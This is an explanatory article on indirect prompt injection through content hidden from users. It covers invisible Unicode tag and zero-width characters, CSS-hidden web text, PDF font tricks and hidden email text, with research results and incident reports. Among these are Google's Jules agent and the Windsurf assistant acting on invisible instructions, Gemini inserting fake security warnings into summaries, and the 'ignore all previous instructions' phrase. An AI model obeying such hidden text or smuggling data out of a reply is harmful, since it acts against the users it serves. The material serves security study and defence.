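# Hidden content and display differences as routes for prompt injection in LLM applications

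## What the user sees and what the model reads

Prompt injection is a security problem in which text makes a large language model (LLM) follow instructions its user or developer did not intend. Applications built on LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read web pages, PDF files, emails and chat messages for their users, and many can also send messages or run other programs. An instruction planted in what an application reads can reach the model without the user typing it.

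The user may not see an injected instruction. The *displayed view* is the page, file or message as it appears on the user's screen. The application sends the model a separate *model input* (also called its context), which is everything the model receives for one response. A *representation gap* is a difference between the displayed view and the model input made from the same source. Most gaps are by-products of ordinary engineering, but some people create them on purpose to get text to the model without the user noticing.

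### From the source file to the screen

A web page starts as a file of HTML, the markup language of the web. It usually comes with CSS, a set of rules for the page's appearance, and often with JavaScript, code that runs in the browser. *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* (Grigorik, 2014) describes how the browser turns these into a visible page. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements, called the DOM, and the CSS into a second tree of style rules. It then combines them into a render tree, which contains only what the page needs to show. The render tree leaves out scripts, metadata, and any element that a style rule marks as not displayed. Finally, the browser computes the sizes and positions of the remaining elements (layout) and fills in the pixels (paint).

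Text that the browser does not draw stays in the file and in the DOM, where other programs can read it. Stylesheets can also put things on the screen that are not in the document tree. In *The rendering pipeline*, Copes gives the example of a style rule that draws a euro sign in front of each price.

### From the source file to the model

The same page reaches a chatbot by a different route when a user asks for a summary. The documentation of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which lets the company's Claude models read content at web addresses, describes the steps. Based on the request, the model issues a fetch for the page. Anthropic's servers retrieve the page's text, or extract the text if the file is a PDF. They add it to the model's input as a block of text, with the address, title and time of retrieval. The model then writes its answer, with citations if the developer has switched them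 on.

None of these steps renders the page. This tool does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser, and it may return a stored copy instead of the latest version. If a developer sets a length limit, the tool cuts off anything beyond it. Newer versions also let the model write code that filters a page before it enters the context. Some other applications give the model an image of the page, so two products can produce different inputs from the same address.

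The model reads the fetched page along with the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's request. The application joins these pieces and gives each a *message role*: system for the developer, user for the user, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for outside material. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes. The roles are markers inside that stream, and the model produces its response one token at a time from the whole stream.

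### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the injected text, often to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in outside content that the model reads. David C illustrates the indirect kind in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) with a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has put hidden text in their CV telling the model to approve it, which the candidate can do without access to the recruiter's system.

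Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues built mock chat applications on OpenAI models, with search, email and memory tools that returned prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, which had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page that the user could not see could change the assistant's behaviour. In most of the demonstrations, the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat also failed to block prompts from a page that it blocked when a user typed them.

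These demonstrations used systems that have since been replaced many times, and they do not report how often such attacks succeed. Their lasting contribution is the observation that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions". Hidden text appeared outside the laboratory almost immediately. The earliest case Murray knows of (*PhantomLint*, 2025) dates from March 2023, when Riedl put white text on his personal web page and Bing's model returned false information about him.

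### Why the model has no reliable boundary

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The standard fix is to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database cannot treat the data as a command. David C argues that this fix can't be applied to LLMs, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no internal distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking which text is data, overlays that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

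Message roles are the main attempt to tell a model how much authority each piece of text has. Developers train models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. To test how much the labels affect a model internally, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical text under every role label so that only the label differed. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and found that style mattered more than the label. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. In other models too, text that sounded like a user registered mainly as user text even under a tool label.

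Position also affects which instruction a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions and varied only how each one was delivered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the share fell to between 23 and 63%. In most conflicts between a developer's policy at the start of the system message and a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction, while the gpt-oss models followed the policy when they acted at all. Training can therefore make models give some priority to the developer's text, though the study included no proprietary models. The models also rarely mentioned such conflicts. In a keyword search, at most 2.9% of the replies to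 two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

Models confuse sources even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 models on prompts in which a user pastes in text, asks for an edit, and types a stray remark underneath. When only a line break separated the remark from the pasted text, the models included it in the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7% of cases. Putting markers around the pasted text reduced the error rate from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced both rates to zero, though a few smaller models still made the mistake. Misplacing a remark is a milder error than obeying a stranger's command, but both arise because the user knows where one source ends and the next begins, while the model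 has to infer this from the text alone.

Models can resist injected commands even when the boundary is weak. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent summarised a web page that contained an ordinary injected command. Most models complied in 0 to 2% of trials; the exception was gpt-oss-20b, at 26%. The researchers suspect that this resistance depends largely on recognising familiar attacks, so it could easily fail against unfamiliar ones. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

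### Three kinds of representation gap

What the user sees can differ from what the model reads in three ways: the model reads something the user cannot see, the user sees something the model does not read, or the two read the source at different times.

Harmless pages often contain text that the model reads but the user does not see. For example, a help page may show a list of questions and hide each answer until the reader clicks. Google forbids hidden text meant to manipulate search rankings but expressly allows folding panels like these. A tool that extracts all the text in the file gives the model every answer too, which is probably what the user wanted. An attacker can use the same difference to hide instructions from the user, by writing in white on a white background or using characters that a computer stores but does not display.

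Some content reaches only the user. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* (rhyannonjoy), a set of informal tests, describes a long programming tutorial that kept its instructions for Python, Java and other languages in tabs that JavaScript fills in. A reader with a browser could open any tab, but the model received only the page title, a preview notice and the placeholder of a drop-down menu. In that test Claude noticed that the material was missing. If it had not, it could have summarised a page it had barely read, even without a prompt injection.

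A difference in timing can mislead even when extraction works perfectly. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a developer who, in July 2026, asked Claude for help trying out a new kind of table in the chat program Slack. The fetch tool returned a stored copy of the documentation, and the model took the outdated text for the current version. Pages and messages can also change after a person has checked them but before the model reads them.

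All three forms are hard to detect from the extracted text alone. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) observe in *CrackedPDFs*, a study of hidden instructions in PDF files, that the user sees one version of a document, the parser (the program that reads the file) extracts another, and the model receives the parser's output. The extracted text cannot fully show how these versions differ, and an application that keeps only that text has nothing to compare it with.

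### What hiding adds, and what it leaves the same

Human review does not catch hidden text. A recruiter who reads a CV before passing it to a model may well notice a visible line addressed to AI systems, and can then discard the file or ignore the score. If the line is invisible, the recruiter can read every visible word and still approve the file. The same applies to a user who looks over an email before asking an assistant to answer it.

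Murray points out that an automated check that examines only text cannot tell whether a document's instructions are visible or hidden. Many honest documents quote such instructions, including Murray's own paper, so a filter that flags them all produces false positives. The evidence of concealment is in the colour, position, font and layering. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that converting a PDF to plain text can discard this evidence before any safety check runs.

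Hiding text does not give it more authority over the model, however. Once a page has been reduced to plain text, the model receives a white-on-white sentence in the same form as one in bold black type. A visible instruction in a product review or forum post can work just as well, particularly if nobody reads the page first. When an assistant works through dozens of search results, nobody reads most of them. An application that removed all hidden text would give users back the chance to notice injected instructions, but it would still be open to prompt injection.

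### Search spam and PDF Mirage

People exploited the difference between what software reads and what a person sees long before LLMs. Early search engines ranked pages partly by how often a search term appeared on them, so sellers filled their pages with repeated keywords. *Spam*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, describes how sellers then coloured the words to match the background to avoid annoying visitors. The search engine's indexer still read the words in the HTML.

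*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) separates boosting techniques, which raise a page's rank, from hiding techniques, which don't affect rank but conceal the boosting from people. The same distinction applies to prompt injection, where the instruction influences the model and the concealment keeps people from seeing the instruction. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam policies, including the one on hidden text, also apply to the AI-generated answers in its search results.

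Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) set a precedent for documents in *PDF Mirage* by creating PDF files that showed readers one text and gave online services another. The services extracted the stored text and ignored the fonts that determine how it looks, while people tend to trust PDFs because common software cannot easily edit them. They reproduced the system that one networking conference used to assign reviewers, using 2,094 papers by 114 committee members, and could steer a submission towards a chosen reviewer. They also got copied work past the plagiarism detector Turnitin with a similarity score low enough to seem natural.

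To test search engines, researchers submitted five well-known papers with the underlying text masked. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed text unrelated to what a reader would see, but the attack failed on Google. The services misled in 2017 could only sort, score or rank a document wrongly. An LLM application that extracts text in the same way may also treat that text as an instruction and act on it with whatever access the user has granted.

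## Characters that are stored but not shown on screen

Markwood and colleagues needed altered fonts to make a PDF store one text and display another. Plain text can hide words without special fonts or formatting, because Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses to store text, includes characters with no visible form. An email, calendar entry, code comment or chat message can contain these characters, and copying the surrounding text usually copies them too.

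### Code points, glyphs and tokens

Unicode gives each character a number, its *code point*, written as "U+" followed by digits and letters. A font supplies *glyphs*, the shapes drawn on screen. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson describe how software displays stored text. It decodes the bytes into code points, looks up the characters they stand for, applies any control characters, and draws the font's glyph for each of the rest. Control characters only affect how their neighbours appear, so the software draws nothing for them. If a font lacks a glyph for an ordinary character, the software usually draws a placeholder such as an empty box, but by convention it draws nothing for characters in some special ranges.

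The tokenizer, the program that splits a model's input text into tokens, works from the stored characters and does not use fonts. A character without a glyph can therefore become a token like any other, unless the application removes it first or the tokenizer cannot represent it.

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) presents a text file that displays as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A short program that lists the stored characters finds twelve more, which spell the blog's name. Some readers saw a row of gibberish instead, because their browsers guessed the file's encoding wrong. The linguist Mark Liberman commented that gibberish would probably be the safer way to display such characters.

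Whether a character is invisible depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace in any of the three, though the paper notes that some might show up in other programs.

### What the invisible characters are for

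The characters that matter most for prompt injection are in the Tags block, U+E0000 to U+E007F. It contains an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character (English letters, digits and punctuation), so a string of tags can spell out an English sentence. Unicode introduced the tags to record what language a text was in, but has since deprecated that use. Their main use now is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Each is a plain black flag followed by tags that name the region, and software that recognises the sequence draws a single flag. According to Unicode's emoji standard, software unaware of tags "will display any sequence of tag characters as invisible".

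Zero-width characters take up no space but affect the letters around them. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner separates two letters that would otherwise merge into one shape. The zero-width joiner does the opposite. Indic scripts need it, and many emojis use it to combine several symbols into one. A filter that deleted every zero-width character would damage ordinary text in Indic scripts.

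Variation selectors choose between different forms of the character before them, for example whether a symbol appears as a colour emoji or in plain black. There are 256 of them, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* credits Paul Butler with showing that they too can carry hidden data. But models seem to need help to read this data. *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), from the security company FireTail, reports that the models it tested carried out instructions hidden this way once the prompt explained how to decode them.

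Text-direction controls are invisible characters that can make text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored, though they don't hide it. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so an Arabic newspaper that quotes an English phrase mixes two directions. Unicode has rules for arranging such mixtures, and the controls let a writer override the rules where they go wrong. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a request to send money to an account number displayed as 1234 but stored as 4321. A translation system put 4321 in its French version.

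### From confusing models to instructing them

Spammers used invisible characters before LLMs existed. In 2018 the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed how to handle zero-width characters in sextortion emails. *Bad Characters*, by Boucher and colleagues, used invisible characters and similar changes to attack machine learning models systematically. It showed that one invisible character, look-alike letter, reordering or deletion could significantly degrade a vulnerable model, and that three could break most models. In one test, a system that judges whether two sentences contradict each other was 99.8% confident that they did. After the researchers added a few zero-width spaces, its confidence fell to 0.3%. Search engines were also vulnerable. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners returned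 none.

These attacks made models fail but did not give them instructions. Many language systems of the time replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so a string of invisible characters reached the model as noise.

*Trojan Source*, a November 2021 post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, announced an attack on people who review computer code. Boucher and Anderson used text-direction controls to make a program look harmless to a reviewer while the compiler, which reads characters in their stored order, received different logic. They produced working examples in twelve programming languages, including a Python program that seems to take money out of a bank account but stops before the subtraction. Such attacks particularly threaten open-source projects, because those projects depend on people reading contributions from strangers.

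Tag characters have been used against LLMs since 11 January 2024, when the researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter. According to Protect AI, his prompt contained a general question about some pasted text, the innocuous-looking visible text itself, and an invisible ending written in tag characters. ChatGPT followed the invisible part and made a picture with the image generator DALL-E. A user could have pasted such a prompt from a website without knowing about the hidden part.

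Within days, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, which can reveal and produce such text. He soon named the technique "ASCII smuggling" in *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*. He applied the name both to tag characters that models read and to those they write. A misled model could put private data into its reply in a form the user can't see, and the user might then pass it on by copying the text or clicking a link. Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant in 2024. Rehberger also pointed out that tag characters, like other hidden text, get past a person who has to approve an action.

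### Why some models read tags as letters

A hidden instruction in tag characters works only if the characters reach the model, the model interprets them as letters, and it follows the instruction. Products differ at each of these stages.

Some providers remove the characters before the model receives them, and some tokenizers discard them. When the characters get through, Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection* says that the tokenizer splits each one into a tag and the ordinary letter it mirrors, so the model can reassemble the message. This is slightly simplified, because the bytes of the Language Log file, which one reader listed in the comments, do not contain the ordinary letters. Each tag letter takes up four bytes. The first three are always the same, and the fourth identifies the letter. A tokenizer that falls back on bytes for rare characters would therefore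 pass on a regular substitution code, which is the sort of pattern a capable model can learn to read. Rehberger suspects that models learned it from tag characters in their training data.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tried to separate these stages. They wanted to help teachers catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. Their hidden instruction told the model to open with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed phrase. By 31 July 2026 they had tested 13 model configurations with 12 trials each. Claude, Gemini, Grok and the largest Qwen model produced the phrase every time, while six configurations never did. They concluded that the tags had not reached the model in five of those six. They think OpenAI removes the tags before the input reaches its GPT-5 models, and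 that the tokenizers of Llama and of Mistral's larger models don't preserve them. The sixth, Qwen2.5-72B, received the tags but never acted on them. The ratings for each model family also draw on vendors' statements and other people's tests, so they are less uniform than results from a single experiment.

Further tests in August produced another outcome, in which Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text, told the user that the message contained concealed instructions, and did not follow them. This is better for the user than silent removal because they learn that someone has tampered with the text.

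In the same tests, when a visible instruction forbade any reminder or closing phrase, Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden instruction in all six trials, and Grok 4.5 did so in five of six. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible instruction every time. A visible sentence telling the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted text worked far better, and the phrase then appeared in at most one trial per model. But a user would need to already suspect hidden instructions to think of adding that sentence.

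### A controlled comparison of five models

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how readily models follow invisible text when it competes with a visible question. Each of the 30 trivia questions came with a hidden instruction to give an answer different from the correct one. Graves hid the instruction in tag characters or in a code made of two zero-width characters. The prompt gave the model no hint, a hint that certain hidden characters were present, or full rules for decoding them. Graves tested each model with and without a tool for running Python code, collecting 8,308 replies in all. A reply counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

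| Model | Compliance without the code tool | Compliance with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These figures average over all the hint levels, and most of the compliance came from prompts with hints. With neither hints nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%, and with the tool and full decoding rules, it reached 98 to 100% in the most susceptible combinations. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't add rules to the developer's instructions, so Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode and the low ones as a measure of how they behave unprompted.

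The two companies' models also differed in which characters they read. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters in every trial, but those in zero-width characters in only 48 to 68%. GPT-5.2 followed zero-width instructions in about 70% of trials and tag instructions almost never. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data may explain this. For tags, it seems more likely that OpenAI removes them. ChatGPT read them in January 2024, and Rehberger reports that OpenAI has since dealt with them in the model or its API.

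Graves's near-zero rate for unhinted prompts is harder to reconcile with the perfect score that Aiersilan and colleagues give the Claude family, including Claude 4, but the tasks were different. Graves's hidden instruction contradicted the user's question, and a reply that gave both answers did not count as compliance. In the assignment study, the hidden instruction only added something to a task that the model could still complete. If that explains the gap, a hidden request that is compatible with the user's is much more likely to succeed than one that replaces it, and a single susceptibility rate for a model means little without a description of the task.

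The effect of wording varied by model. When the hidden text told the model to ignore all previous instructions, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that training had made these two models less likely to follow text containing that phrase. But compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4.

### Jules, Windsurf and Gemini

Rehberger's August 2025 post on Embrace The Red, *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, demonstrates an attack with hidden tag characters on Jules, Google's coding agent. The user asked Jules to work on a GitHub issue, a request for a change that anyone may be able to post on a project's page. The issue visibly asked for a harmless comment in the code, but invisible text also asked for an extra function. Jules added the function, then compiled and ran the program. The Jules interface did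 not show the hidden characters, but the expanded steps of its plan showed their effects, so a careful user could have noticed. In the demonstration, Jules approved the plan automatically.

Rehberger had reported the underlying behaviour of Gemini models to Google on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. Gemini models followed hidden tags less reliably then, but according to Rehberger this changed with Gemini 2.5 in 2025. He reported the Jules case on 26 May 2025 and had heard nothing about its status when he published.

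Another of his reports concerned Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant called Cascade. *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* shows a file that looks empty but contains tag characters. When the assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it read the characters and called a web tool. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to notice them without treating them as instructions. The invisibility makes an attack harder to spot, but Rehberger considers it less serious than the assistant's ability to call tools without asking. Windsurf acknowledged his report of 30 May 2025 and then stopped answering. After he began publishing a series of such reports, the company contacted him and said it was working on fixes. Other coding assistants, including Amp and Amazon Q Developer, already handled the characters in the application.

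FireTail's report on Gemini drew the most public attention. FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos tested several chatbots, and the company reported the Gemini problem to Google on 18 September 2025. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* reproduces one of the demonstrations, which used a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Tag characters in the stored title spelled out that the meeting was optional, and Gemini repeated this to the recipient. Hidden text could also change the description, link and organiser that Gemini reported. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation first.

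Google declined to fix the problem. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google put the responsibility on the user.

This view has some merit for the calendar demonstration. Gemini gave the user false information but took no action based on it, and the information would cause harm only if the user believed the false organiser or followed the false link. An attacker can also put a false name or a bad link in a visible invitation, so removing tag characters would not end deceptive invitations.

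Looking closely at the message, the usual defence against social engineering, is little help here, however, because the calendar entry looks normal and the false details come from an assistant that the user has good reason to trust. Google's classification also fits badly with its acceptance of the same behaviour as a bug in 2024. In the Jules demonstration, the agent carried out the hidden instruction itself, so the attacker did not need to deceive anyone after the user assigned the task. Social engineering fairly describes what the calendar demonstration achieved, but not the behaviour that made it possible, whose consequences depend on the assistant's permissions. Both Gemini models in Aiersilan and colleagues' tests still showed that behaviour in August 2026, following the hidden text in every trial run without a guard.

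Reports disagree about which other products are at risk. *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*, BeyondMachines' summary of FireTail's results, lists Grok and DeepSeek as vulnerable, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as safe because they remove the characters. Yet Rehberger named Anthropic among the companies whose models remained susceptible, and Aiersilan and colleagues found that tags reached Claude unfiltered. A company's chat product may filter text that its API lets through, and either can change without notice, so a list of safe products is useful only if it includes the date and exact versions.

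### The phishing campaign of 2026

The largest known criminal use of tag characters was to evade phishing detection, not to instruct a model. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft found it while looking for prompt injection in email. The first version of Microsoft's rule for detecting tag characters kept matching messages that contained the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emoji. With those excluded, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers sending each other test messages.

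On 9 February 2026, the daily count rose from about 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million. Nearly all of the increase came from senders whose names suggested business loans and credit and who used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. The volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, fell almost to nothing every weekend, and dropped sharply after 15 May. The wider phishing campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

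In the messages that Microsoft examined, the senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", but had not hidden any instructions. A person still read the word normally, but a filter searching for that exact sequence of letters would not find it. A machine-learning filter could also miss it, because the tokenizer might split the word into two fragments and an unfamiliar character.

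In prompt injection, hidden characters add text that the model reads but the person can't see. In these messages, they added no text and were meant to stop software from recognising the words while a person could still read them. The same trick appeared earlier, with different characters, in the sextortion emails of 2018 and in *Bad Characters*. The hidden characters did little to get these messages past Microsoft's filters, which flagged over 99% of them by other signs, such as the sender's reputation and the links. ActiveCampaign said its moderation system reached the same verdicts on altered and unaltered messages and treated heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious in itself.

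## Text hidden in web pages, emails and Markdown files

Web pages, HTML emails and Markdown files can hide text written in ordinary letters. The program that displays them follows formatting rules that the program preparing them for a model may ignore. A filter for invisible characters doesn't catch this text, which contains none.

### Why extraction keeps words the browser leaves out

A CSS rule selects elements and sets properties for them, such as colour, size and position. The browser combines these rules with the HTML to determine whether and how to draw an element's text. The rules are often in a separate file, so a paragraph that nobody will see can look the same in the HTML as the paragraphs around it.

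As Saxton explains in *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026), a basic text extractor reads the HTML and keeps the text nodes, the parts of the DOM that hold the page's words. It doesn't apply the CSS, so it can't detect that a browser would draw some of those words in white on white or leave them out. This is a sensible shortcut for most pages, since running a full browser takes more time and computing power.

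In Writesonic's *AI crawler study*, all six AI assistants read text that a stylesheet made invisible or fully transparent, and five read text in elements that a browser would not display. None read text that the stylesheet adds before or after an element, like the euro signs in Copes's example. But Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation* reports that some assistants apply stylesheets and strip hidden elements, and that tools differ significantly. Both are informal tests by software companies, and Arcjet calls its findings early.

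### Where a page can hide text

The simplest way to hide an element is to tell the browser not to display it, which keeps it out of the render tree. The technique is hard to ban because collapsed menus and tab panels also use it. PixieBrix's *Rules reference* describes a filter that removes many kinds of invisible text before an agent reads a page, but keeps undisplayed elements so that menus and tabs still work.

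Other text is laid out and painted but invisible. It may match its background, be fully transparent, have a font size of zero, or sit far outside the page. Murray calls matching colours the most common method. To find such text, a program has to work out colours, sizes and positions, which means doing much of what a browser does. Websites often place text off the screen to help blind visitors, whose screen readers read it aloud. The PixieBrix filter keeps this text too, because agents may need it to find the prices in Amazon's search results.

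Text can also be hidden beneath another element, such as an image or a panel. Its colour and size may be normal, so checking the text element alone would not reveal that it is hidden. MIT Technology Review's paywall uses this method legitimately, loading an article's text and then covering it with a pop-up that asks the visitor to subscribe or log in. According to Digital Scholarship's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, both AI browsers, could read the article anyway, so the representation gap benefited the user and harmed the publisher.

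Comments, metadata and image descriptions are normally hidden from readers without any CSS. A comment is a note for people who edit the file. Metadata describes the page to search engines and other software. An image description, or alt text, replaces a picture when it fails to load or when a screen reader reads the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a large survey of injected instructions on the web, found about 70% of them in places that browsers do not render, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page.

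### A page about bin collections

In September 2026 Saxton published an imitation of a council's web page about bin collections and planted six instructions for AI assistants in it. The page listed a subscription at £52 a year, and one instruction told the assistant to say it was free. The others asked the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, start another agent, and email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address. Four of the six instructions remained after text extraction.

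| Where the instruction was | Visible to a visitor? | Reached the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element set not to display | No | Yes | The extractor ignores the display setting and keeps the words |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes | The extractor ignores colour |
| One-pixel element, also hidden from screen readers | No | Yes | The extractor ignores size, and the element still contains words |
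| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | It is ordinary page text |
| HTML comment | No | No | A comment is not a text node |
| Alt text of an image | No, if the image loads | No | The description is a property of the image, not a text node |

The model therefore received the price of £52 and, a few lines further down, an instruction to tell the user it was free.

Saxton asked about the bins by phone, through a run set up like one of his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. In all three cases the assistant gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and acted on none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one page on one person's home system. Saxton does not treat the refusals as protection,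 because another page will word its instructions differently.

He relies instead on limits outside the model. Only one part of his system may read web pages, and its tools are read-only. If any part reads a page, a separate program blocks that part from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the run. The test did not trigger these limits, so he checks them separately by replaying tool calls.

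The split of four to two depends on the extractor as much as on the hiding places. A different extractor might keep image descriptions, which can be useful to a model that doesn't receive the images, and an application that passes on the whole HTML file will include the comments as well. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built web pages with hidden instructions and gave two open-weight models both the whole HTML and the visible text to summarise. One instruction, in the metadata of a page of customer reviews, was to write the summary in the style of a pirate, and the model followed it.

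Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B IT on 22 (16%). Metadata accounted for 17 of Llama's 41 cases and comments for 12, so comments, which never reached Saxton's assistant, were among the more productive hiding places here. These are counts rather than success rates for each hiding place, because the researchers chose where to hide the instruction on each page at random. Both models are now old, and the instruction asked for a pirate voice, which is harmless and gives a model no reason to refuse. In newer systems too, metadata and comments can influence a model if the application passes them on.

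### Hidden text in email summaries

Most email programs display HTML and apply at least some CSS, so an email can hide text in the same ways as a web page. Spammers have long done this to confuse filters. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* calls the practice hidden text salting and describes its widespread use in malicious emails, where senders add irrelevant words that recipients never see. Legitimate emails also hide content, so a mail provider can't simply reject every message that does.

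*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) reported that hidden text in an email could also control what Gemini, Google's assistant, told the recipient about it. A researcher had submitted the flaw to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. The demonstration email contained a harmless visible message and an instruction that Gmail displayed as blank space. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call.

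The email needed no link or attachment, two things that filters and careful readers look for. The warning also appeared in Google's summary panel, where it looked like a message from Google. Figueroa rated the risk moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk, but each recipient still had to ask for a summary and then believe the warning. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports a repeat of the test in which Gemini included a link as well.

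TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports that Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the technique. The mitigations Google published after similar reports in 2024 had not stopped this version. Later in 2025, Google declined to deal with tag characters in calendar entries, telling FireTail that they could only help to deceive a person. That response is hard to reconcile with its earlier one, because the fake password warning also worked by deceiving a person.

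Figueroa mainly recommended that Google remove invisible text before it reaches the model. He also suggested that companies using Gemini check finished summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This check doesn't depend on how, or whether, the sender hid the instruction. But it would produce false positives, because many legitimate emails contain phone numbers and links.

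### Emails that change when someone forwards them

An email can also display different text once it is forwarded. Lutra Security's *Kobold letters*, published in March 2024, opens with an example in which a manager receives what looks like a few questions from a potential customer and forwards the email to an employee. The forwarded copy shows a request for a large transfer, which was hidden in the original. The employee checks that the message came from the manager and calls to confirm it, and the manager, who saw only the questions, says yes.

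When someone forwards an email, the mail program usually places the original inside another HTML element, which changes the original's position in the DOM. CSS rules can depend on that position, so the original sender can write a rule that reveals or hides text only after the email is forwarded. The person forwarding it sees nothing unusual because the change appears only to the new recipient.

Lutra Security demonstrated this in Thunderbird and in the web version of Outlook. Gmail instead removed all styling from forwarded emails, so hidden text became visible but visible text could not disappear. It removed the styling only after the message was sent, so the person forwarding it had no chance to notice the hidden text.

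The company reported the problem to all three developers on 5 March 2024. Mozilla discussed possible mitigations for Thunderbird but postponed them. Microsoft closed the report after deciding to take no immediate action, and Google confirmed in April that it was working on a fix. Users can protect themselves by turning off HTML email or viewing it in a restricted mode. Developers face a harder choice, because blocking stylesheets would break many newsletters and other ordinary emails.

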